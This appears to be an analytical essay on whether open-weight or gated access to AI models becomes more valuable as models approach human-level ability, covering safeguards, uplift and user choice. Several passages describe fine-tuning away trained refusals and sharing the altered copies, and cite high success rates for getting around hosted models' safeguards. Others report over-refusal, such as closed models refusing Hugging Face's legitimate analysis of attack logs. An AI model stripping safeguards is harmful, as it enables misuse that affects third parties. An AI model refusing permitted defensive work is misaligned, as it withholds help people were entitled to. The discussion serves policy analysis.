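# Does human-level AI make open models or gated access more valuable?

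## Open weights, gated access and what it means to match most people

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, together with a program that runs it. The company that trains a model can publish the file, so that anyone can download, run and change it, or keep the file on its own computers and let people use the model under certain conditions. It is an open question whether the relative value of these two arrangements will change once models match or exceed most people at cognitive tasks.

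One argument, which can be called the preference argument, is that people whose model is already cleverer than they need will care less about extra intelligence and more about freedom from restrictions, which makes openness more valuable. The stakes argument is that a more capable model does more damage if misused, which makes control over access more valuable. Large companies are on both sides of the dispute. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, pressing for more American open models, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, favours caution. Both arguments depend on loosely used words, especially "open", "restricted" and "human-level", and neither can be tested until those words are defined.

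### From closed to open

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), and so they hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains the file gets most of what that money paid for.

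An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models "open source", but Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves that term for releases that include the weights, the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. Some research requires more than the weights. Researchers working with Olmo, a fully open language model from Ai2, added new information to its training data and tracked what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone. But anyone who only wants to run a model, or to change what it will and won't do, needs only the weights. That is why Özcan and her co-authors treat access to weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance.

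Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released in full, such as Olmo.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct use at all | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted application | Use through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
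| Programming interface (API) | Requests from the user's own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Further training on the user's examples, without the file | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | The file | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | The file and the means of studying how it came about | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
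| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | Olmo (Ai2) | No |

Gated access means using a model only through its developer's service, on conditions the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. It includes apps, programming interfaces, hosted fine-tuning and vetted access, in which approved users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the general public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concedes that dividing models into open and closed is crude, since licences, documentation and safeguards vary a lot within each group. Zhang keeps the division because developers must choose whether to publish the weights, and publishing them changes the developers' relationship to the model.

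One common arrangement doesn't fit the table well: a company hosts an open-weight model it did not train and sells access to it. Customers must follow that company's rules, much as they would with a gated model, but they can switch to another host of the same model or run it at home. How practical it is to run a model at home depends on its size. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on the website Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. The smallest run on a laptop. For the largest, being free to download the model mostly means being able to choose which company hosts it.

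### What a host keeps and a publisher gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's computers, so the host can monitor and restrict use. Automated systems read the traffic and can connect requests that would look harmless on their own. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. The host can also refuse certain requests, cap how many it accepts, require proof of identity or block whole regions.

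The host can also update the model. When somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the host changes the filter or the model once, and every user gets the new version with their next request. A publisher of weights can post a corrected file but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot ensure that anyone adopts it. Finally, the host can revoke access by closing one account or shutting the model down for everybody.

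A publisher has few substitutes for these powers. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it deters only people who fear a lawsuit. Özcan and her co-authors cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a dangerous file, which stops many casual users but not someone who has already saved a copy or knows someone who has.

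Gated access is still not secure. Bengio and colleagues review evidence that people who try to get around the safeguards of hosted models still succeed at a high rate. The host's advantage is mainly that it can respond afterwards. Thieves could also steal the weights, which would give them something like an open-weight model, but one the developer had not prepared for release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

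The host's powers also affect people who mean no harm. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse a hack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026, its questions set off the security filters of closed models, so it used an open one instead. Requests from a defender reconstructing an attack can look much like those from an attacker planning one. Hosted models also offer less privacy, because the host receives whatever its users type, while someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to send anything to anyone.

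### Openness and constraint

A constraint is anything that stops a user from getting a result the model could produce. Some constraints are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to decline certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Identity checks and regional blocks apply before the user reaches the model. Licence terms prohibit some uses but don't technically prevent them.

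Someone who downloads a model gets the weights, including any refusals trained into them, but none of the systems that surrounded the weights on the developer's servers. An open model is therefore not necessarily less constrained than a hosted one. An open-weight model may be trained to refuse many requests, while a hosted model may refuse very few because its owner has decided to be permissive. How often a particular model refuses has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from how the developer released it.

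The user of an open-weight model can change its constraints. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, in this case of it complying with requests it used to decline. A user can also delete surrounding code that blocks harmful uses. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model in this way, according to *Media Monitor*, and Özcan and her co-authors cite work in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this deliberately, but they may not need the skill, since one person can alter the model and share the altered copy.

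The same ability could also let a school make a model stricter than its developer did. A hospital could adapt one to its own style of medical notes, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect could train one on their own texts.

Some limits are harder to remove. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it, so users have nothing hidden to unlock. Strictly speaking, this is an incapacity rather than a constraint. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

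The preference argument supports open models only if users want to set the constraints themselves or doubt that a permissive host will stay permissive. Users who just want fewer refusals can get them from a permissive host.

### What "matches most people" could mean

A system with the general cognitive abilities of a human being is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and researchers have defined it in many ways. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, a framework that set out stages on the way to general intelligence. It treated ability as continuous and judged systems on how capable they are and across how wide a range of tasks.

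*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper from the same company, gives the phrase "better than most people" a nearly exact meaning. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper proposes giving the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to an AI system and to a large representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then recording the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

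They expect that a system above the median on all ten faculties would do well in many real-world settings, while one below the median on even a single faculty would probably struggle in some. They also found large gaps in existing tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers had yet to build the complete profile.

Even this definition leaves "most people" ambiguous. A system just above the median on every faculty beats half the sample at each one, but not necessarily the same half. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all of them, and everybody else could beat the system at something. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the real share would be larger, though it could never exceed one half. People also use "human-level" for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty,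 which would beat about 90 per cent of people on all ten if the abilities were unrelated.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a different yardstick, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and sorted them into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Those totals are out of date, but the uneven scores behind them are still instructive. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four of the ten points for working memory, and none for storing new long-term memories.

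Researchers describe such profiles as jagged, and they arise partly from how developers build models. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, so it is strong in subjects people have written a lot about. Developers then train it further, which works best on problems whose answers a computer can check and so favours mathematics and programming. They also let it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that this technique produced the largest gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, and a model with fixed weights has no natural way to learn from last week's work. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

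This unevenness makes any single score hard to interpret. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because exceptional strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent, but it might be useless for any job that depends on the tenth.

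A second difficulty is that a claim that a model beats most people holds only for some set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the person making the claim usually chooses the set and can widen or narrow it afterwards. The paper also offers the best defence of task-based definitions, which is that if a system does expert-grade work across a wide span of paid tasks, insisting on some further kind of generality starts to look like metaphysics. This practical view seems about right for the choice between open and gated models, because users and attackers want help with particular tasks. But it means that "matches most people" can only be a rough marker for being better than the median adult at most of the cognitive tasks that people commonly set.

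### Two results above the experts

On some tasks, current systems far exceed that marker. On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Earlier medical systems typically took in all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO works in steps, Lapid (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. A coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in.

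EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36 per cent of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

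The physicians were generalists working alone, so the study doesn't show how the system compares with a team of specialists. The cases were simulations, and nobody measured whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, the system beat the physicians by a wide margin on cases that the median adult could hardly begin.

In mathematics, an AI working on an open problem is compared with everyone who has ever tried to solve it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes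 the proof as found with Claude and notes that it also settles the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean user community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the underlying proof. Rubinstein's own run, which included an independent program's check of nearly 1.5 million component declarations, finished without an error.

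*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account of the months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude behind the claimed proof. *Quanta* contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which needed only a single prompt. So anyone can use some of a model's abilities, but others appear only when the user is already very skilled, and this is also true of users with bad intentions.

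### Good enough for the user, good enough for the attacker

The preference argument and the stakes argument both depend on models becoming good enough, but for different things. For a user, a model is good enough when it does the task so well that more capability adds little, which economists would call saturation. For an attacker, a model is good enough when it removes the main obstacle that has kept them from succeeding. There is no reason to expect these two levels of capability to be the same, and neither is defined by what the median person can do.

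A model can be impressive at most of a harmful task and still barely improve an attacker's chance of success if it doesn't help with the main obstacle. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a person has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of four of them but only a 1 per cent chance of completing the fifth. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7 per cent. A model that makes the four easy steps certain raises it to 1 per cent. A model that doesn't help with those steps but gives the person an even chance at the hard one raises it to about 33 per cent. Researchers call this increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task "uplift". The numbers are invented, and real steps are seldom independent of one another, but the point still holds.

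A letter asking the tax office to waive a penalty for late filing has to get the facts straight, cite the right rule and make the right request. Beyond that, more ability doesn't help. Most literate adults could write one in an evening with some guidance, so the user's level lies at or below the ability of the median person, and models passed it some time ago. The corresponding attacker sends fake tax letters to frighten people into paying. A model at about the same low level can write these fluently, which removes one of the attacker's obstacles, and Bengio and colleagues count scams and fraud among the misuses of AI that are already well documented. The attacker still has to reach the victims and collect the money without getting caught, and a better letter helps with neither. If every task were like this one, the preference argument would be hard to reject.

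For flaws in widely used software, however, comparing a model with the median adult is not useful, because the median adult cannot read the code. The software's maintainer and an attacker need much the same skill, and a tool that finds flaws for one will find them for the other. The level of capability each needs may still differ. As Zhang notes, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, whereas defenders have to guard against all of them, write repairs and get people to install them. In neglected software, models may well reach the attacker's level before the defender's. Saturation is also doubtful here, because the maintainer's safety depends on what attackers can find, so a model that was good enough stops being good enough once attackers have a better one.

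With pathogens, the two levels can be far apart. Models were giving good answers years ago to nurses asking how a virus spreads and students revising for exams. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak needs knowledge, practical laboratory skill, materials and time, and the main obstacle depends on the person. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and the time they are prepared to spend. A lone novice with savings lacks the knowledge, while a state laboratory already employs people who have it. The attacker's level for pathogens therefore depends on who the attacker is, and it makes little sense to ask whether a model has reached it without specifying that.

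A model that repeats what is in textbooks adds little, since people can already read the textbooks. One that can explain why an experiment failed comes closer to the skill that people normally gain from years of laboratory work. OpenAI tested for this skill in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's most capable closed model at the time on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to their new models that year because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help, and a written test doesn't show how much they would help in a laboratory.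 Even so, the right comparison for this skill is with experts rather than the median adult.

A model no better than the median adult at virology would give an attacker nothing new, however well it did on other tests, because the attacker already has an ordinary person's abilities. That reasoning fails for fraud, because a thousand assistants of ordinary ability can write to far more victims than one swindler can. Models are also uneven, so one may remove an expert-level obstacle in biology while still falling below the median at counting objects in a picture. The choice between open and gated release depends partly on whether a model becomes good enough for users at a given task long before it becomes useful to attackers. If so, a developer can publish weights that serve nearly everyone at little risk, but if both happen together, as they may with software flaws, publishing the weights also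 gives attackers what they need.

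## The argument that users will prefer less constrained systems

The preference argument has no standard statement. Its parts turn up in essays, interviews and comment threads, usually one or two at a time. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2023) came close to stating all of it in a comment about ChatGPT's refusal to write on topics that a large company might find controversial. If companies shackled their models in ways people disliked, and open alternatives were reasonably close in quality, the reader expected that "the users would just defect". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

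1. For most tasks, extra capability adds little value once a model is good enough.
2. Constraints cost users something.
3. A less constrained model that is good enough is available.
4. So users switch to it.
5. So openness becomes more valuable.

*When will language models be good enough?* (2026), an essay by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, is about the first step. Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, makes the same point in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived* (2026), saying that you don't need "Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket". The programmer George Hotz goes further in *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class* (2026), arguing that "human intelligence is enough" as long as civilisation consists of people. Hotz also supports the third step, saying that the best Chinese open models are 6 to 12 months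 behind the leaders and that he runs one on a computer under the desk. None of the three defends the whole chain, and each has doubts about some part of it.

### A rule for choosing a model

Whether a user should switch depends on how much the constraints cost and how much worse the less constrained model is. A simple rule puts both on one scale. Suppose a task is worth V dollars to the user if it goes well. A model refuses it with probability r, succeeds with probability s when it doesn't refuse, and costs p to use. The expected value of giving the task to that model is then

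V × (1 − r) × s − p

A hypothetical gated model refuses 5 per cent of requests, and an open one refuses 1 per cent. The numbers below are invented and leave out price, which is the same for both models.

| Task | Gated model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, worth $10 | 10 × 0.95 × 0.98 = $9.31 | 10 × 0.99 × 0.95 = $9.41 |
| Hard, worth $1,000 | 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.60 = $570 | 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.30 = $297 |

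The open model is worth about ten cents more than the gated model on the routine task and $273 less on the hard one. At equal prices, the sum at stake, V, doesn't affect which model is better, because it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The open model is better whenever its success rate is more than 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 96 per cent, of the gated model's. Its rate is 97 per cent of the gated model's on the routine task, but only 50 per cent on the hard one. A difference in refusals of this size therefore makes up for only a very small shortfall in ability.

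The value of the task matters again once the two models are equally capable. If both always succeeded, the open model's lower refusal rate would be worth 4 per cent of the task's value, which is 40 cents on the $10 task and $40 on the $1,000 one. The preference argument therefore predicts a large shift only if models become good enough at valuable tasks, because users have only a weak reason to care about openness on low-value ones.

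Refusal rates also depend heavily on the work. After the July 2026 attack, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attacker's recorded actions, which numbered more than 17,000 according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The company's team then analysed them with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. For a user in that position, the gated model's refusal rate r is close to 1, and an open model that succeeds half the time is a much better choice.

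### Whether extra capability stops mattering

Raffel compares language models to airliners. When Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving Atlantic flight times wasn't worth the expense and noise. Raffel suspects that progress in language models could level off in the same way. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising about fivefold a year, and simple requests, such as one for a taco recipe, don't require a model that can resolve open mathematical conjectures.

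In Raffel's other example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to fix a small bug in a user interface. Fable built a custom system for running the program and taking screenshots, and after a great deal of computing it changed two lines of styling code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better, and that in cases like this extra capability mostly lets people be lazy.

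The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks. Passengers would have been glad to arrive sooner, but supersonic seats stayed expensive, whereas AI capability gets cheaper. Raffel also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Users who are content with this year's ordinary model may find next year that a much better one costs the same, and they don't need a pressing reason to switch.

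Low use also suggests that many people already have all the capability they want. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), discusses people who use AI at most once or twice a week and have no use for it on an ordinary day. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". More intelligence would add little for these users, but there isn't much reason to think refusals are holding them back either.

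Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) that professionals who rely on coding agents (models that carry out programming work over many steps) will always pay more for the best. They adopted the agents to get more done, not because they are lazy. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools. If greater intelligence stopped being useful, closed companies could still compete on speed or on work done per watt.

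*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the open model Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the researchers' own selection of tests. The researchers still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products and to tests being an imperfect guide to real work. A model can therefore look good enough in a comparison but disappoint the people who use it.

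The cost of mistakes also favours the stronger model. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) published a similar choice rule that puts a dollar price on each error, each second of delay and each failure to answer. They compared six models on difficult mathematics questions. When delay didn't matter, the slower, more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When a minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake. For meaningful work, they normally advise using the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than running the model.

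The same consideration changes the routine example. The choice rule treats a failure as worth nothing, when a failure that the user doesn't notice may do damage. If each one costs E dollars, the expected value becomes

(1 − r) × (s × V − (1 − s) × E) − p

With the earlier numbers, the gated model overtakes the open one once E exceeds about $3.11, and a wrong figure in a $10 report could easily cost more than that.

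People are also giving models longer jobs. Suppose a job has 25 steps, all of which must succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes the job about 60 per cent of the time, while a model at 95 per cent completes it about 28 per cent of the time. These are almost the success rates of the hard task in the table, yet few users would notice the difference between the two models in single answers. Even when individual tasks reach saturation, the jobs that people assemble from them can remain far from it. Azhar expects something similar, telling Fast Company Middle East that cheap, good-enough models create habits which eventually lead to demand "that only the frontier can satisfy".

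When people use AI to compete with each other, a more capable model may always give them an advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each employee's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The participants were a self-selected group of colleagues, and Anthropic profits when people buy stronger models. Still, bargaining seems unlikely to stop rewarding ability at any particular level, since each side benefits from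 being better than the other.

A defender of the preference argument can reply that most tasks aren't contests. Someone who wants a recipe, for example, loses nothing if a neighbour has a better model. Long jobs are also less of a problem if users can detect mistakes. If a test catches every failed step and the model gets one more independent attempt at that step, the 95 per cent model completes the 25-step job about 94 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for the better model. Raffel recommends roughly this approach, proposing that people put more effort into the systems around good-enough models. Catalini similarly argues in *Intelligence wants to be free* that specialised data, checking and expertise can deliver the same results without a company relying on its model to set it apart.

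Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that running a cheap model six times to get one correct answer may cost almost nothing, but almost every user would rather pay $20 a month for an answer that is nearly sure to be right the first time. That seems true of individuals but much less true of businesses that automate the retries. Lambert expects such a business to find an open model that is good enough for a particular task, set it up at some expense and never replace it. On this view, closed companies keep the most demanding work while a larger and more scattered market develops around open models.

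Hotz's version is the hardest to defend because it sets the good-enough level at human intelligence for everything. Hotz admits that superhuman intelligence might bring an enormous compounding return, but answers that people wouldn't be able to understand it. They could still benefit without understanding it, as patients do from diagnoses they can't follow. Mathematicians can likewise rely on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading all 17 million lines, now that the Lean community has certified it. AI may already answer most requests well enough, but the case is much less clear when requests are weighted by value, because better answers are worth most in the work people pay experts to do.

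### What constraints cost users and what they prevent

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied what people dislike about gated models by examining 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer. Some members resented filters they saw as paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They used models with the refusals removed for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

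Many of their other reasons had nothing to do with refusals. One member's work broke when a gated service changed without notice. Another used models in therapy and had to keep patients' words private. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (fragments of text) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Openness is worth more to these people than the choice rule suggests, because r captures only refusals. Their complaints show what openness can offer, but they are enthusiasts who had sought out a forum on local models, so we can't infer how many other people want the same things.

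Some constraints help users. In *Are better models better?*, Evans (2025) asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave several wrong numbers, even after Evans supplied the document and explained where to look. Claude declined to answer, warning that it would probably make up the number. Models have become much better at such lookups, but the example still exposes the choice rule's assumption that refusals fall at random. If a model declines mainly the requests it would have got wrong, its refusals do the user little harm and may help a good deal.

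Evans couldn't check the number without doing all the work again. This problem gets worse as models improve, because users ask for more things they couldn't have produced themselves. Participants in Project Deal had trouble judging results even in a market for second-hand goods. Of the 28 who had a Haiku agent in one mixed market and an Opus agent in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise they were worse off.

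A refusal is obvious to everyone, but users can miss many of a model's mistakes. Those who do will tend to overrate an unconstrained model and underrate a capable one. This bias supports the prediction that users will prefer less constrained systems, because they may switch even when the choice rule favors staying. But it also makes their preference much weaker evidence that switching leaves them better off.

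The best reply is that a model can protect users without overruling them. Claude could have given Evans the same warning and then attempted the question. Someone who controls an open-weight model can keep the warnings and remove the refusals, or ask a trusted organisation to decide which ones to keep. Refusing Hugging Face's own attack logs also did nothing to protect the company. The argument's second step therefore still holds for users who know what they are giving up. It is weaker for people working beyond their own knowledge, who benefit most from a model that outperforms most humans.

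### Whether a good-enough open model will be available

Open models are already good enough for many tasks. Raffel cites reports that recent open-weight models, with good surrounding software, make useful coding agents on modest home computers and approach the usefulness of the leading closed models of late 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match the first leading closed model of an era fell by about half from each era to the next. It took them 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, when Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5.

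The best open models are too large to run on a desktop computer. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it, and Commey remarks that "downloadable" is still far from "usable" for anyone without such equipment. Most people would therefore depend on a hosting company. Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, also expects closed models to become much better than open ones in fields such as law and healthcare, where much of the training material isn't on the public web.

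Future open releases are less certain than past ones. Meta had done more than any other American firm to popularise open weights, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as superintelligence approached. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from open releases. Hotz points out that the top open models all come from China, where circumstances could change.

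Funding open models is a further problem. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, contrasts open-source software, which depends mainly on people contributing their time, with models, which need expensive hardware and energy. If open developers also rely on distillation, training their models on the outputs of closed ones, then closed companies pay part of the development costs. The shift that the preference argument predicts could then hurt open models, because users who leave closed companies take away revenue that pays for research from which open models benefit. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, also worries that free releases will dwindle as costs rise, and hopes for public funding.

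Yet nobody can recall weights that are already public. If a task has reached saturation, an open model that does it well today will do it equally well in ten years, even if no one releases another. An end to new releases would mostly hurt users whose needs keep growing, and those who need up-to-date knowledge or protection against ever stronger attackers. The third step is therefore fairly secure for the tasks where the first step is true. For other tasks, it depends on companies and governments continuing to fund models that they release for free.

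### Why users may not switch

A user with access to both models can send each request to the gated one first and turn to the open one after a refusal. If the two models refuse independently of each other, the routine task is then worth $9.31 plus 5 per cent of $9.41, or about $9.78 before prices, compared with $9.41 for the open model alone. The hard task rises from $570 to about $585. So even where the open model is worth more than the gated one on its own, it is better to use the gated model first and keep the open one in reserve. After the attack, Hugging Face similarly recommended that hosted systems keep their safeguards and that organisations have a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject.

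An open model kept as a backup may be worth having even if it processes very few requests. Market shares measure how much people use each kind of model, so they would not reflect most of that value.

Inconvenience also keeps people from switching to open models. Even members of r/LocalLLaMA, who had an unusual interest in the subject, complained about scattered software and complicated installation, according to Lee and colleagues. One wondered why running a model at home should be harder than running the Firefox browser. Hosted open models remove most of the difficulty, but their users give up some of the privacy and control that attracted the forum's members. Weinbach adds that people seldom settle for a merely adequate version of something they use every day, and often regret it when they do.

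Gated companies can also relax their filters to keep users who are about to leave. The LWN reader argued that good open alternatives would limit how far companies could restrict their models. Users would then get what they wanted without switching, and the pressure from open models would have helped them even if few of them ever downloaded one. If companies relaxed their filters until the refusal rates were equal, the choice rule would give the open model no advantage, and only privacy, cost and control would remain as reasons to choose it.

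### What users want and what is good for everyone

The last step, from what users choose to what is valuable, needs an extra assumption because the choice rule includes only gains and losses to the user. A person who switches to a less constrained model benefits from fewer refusals. If the same model helps somebody else commit fraud, the harm falls on a victim who had no part in the choice.

Even rare harm can outweigh a small convenience. In the routine example, the open model had an advantage of a little under ten cents. If one use in every million allowed someone to do an extra $100,000 of damage, the average harm would be ten cents per use, which would more than cancel that advantage. These figures are also invented, and the actual harm depends on what attackers can do with a given model. Evidence about users' preferences can't settle how large it is, because the people who would be harmed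 aren't the ones choosing the model.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly dismissed the problem, arguing that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available. That is true, but the objection is about how many people could do serious damage and how much they could do. Raffel takes the risk more seriously and considers malicious use a greater concern about open models than the difficulty of running them, but rejects keeping models closed as the solution. Raffel would rather make open models so expensive to retrain for harmful purposes that misuse isn't worthwhile, while conceding that complete protection isn't feasible. Artzi sees plenty of self-interest on both sides and grants that the safeguards on closed models can fail, but compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet.

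Private and social value also differ for companies that restrict access. Commey notes that gated access brings a developer subscription income, usage data and dependent customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer that keeps those profits but doesn't bear the loss of defensive work outsiders could have done with the model may restrict it more than is good for society. Open release can be excessive for similar reasons. A company may publish weights to undercut a competitor or establish its own technology as the standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

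The best reply in defence of the preference argument's fifth and last step is that if neither users nor developers take full account of other people, a developer's decision to keep a model gated is no better evidence of social value than a user's decision to stop using it. Outsiders can also gain from openness, through independent checks on models, competition between suppliers and services that keep working when one company's system fails. Only the harm that a release adds counts against it, and that may be small if attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere. These points still don't prove the fifth step, because although users' gains from fewer refusals count, the harm to other people could grow faster than those gains as models improve.

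## What users choose when models differ in quality and restrictions

According to the preference argument, people will give up some quality to escape restrictions. No study has tested this directly with a large group of users. But researchers have recorded how people vote when a model refuses them, and companies that route software developers' requests to AI models publish figures on which models their customers use and pay for.

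### How people react to a refusal

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, used them to train a classifier that was right 88 per cent of the time, and ran it on the whole collection. The classifier separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request seems harmful or improper, from technical ones, in which the model lacks the information or tools it needs.

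Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Models that refuse often may also be worse in other ways, so Pasch ran a regression that controlled for the competing models and the length of their answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

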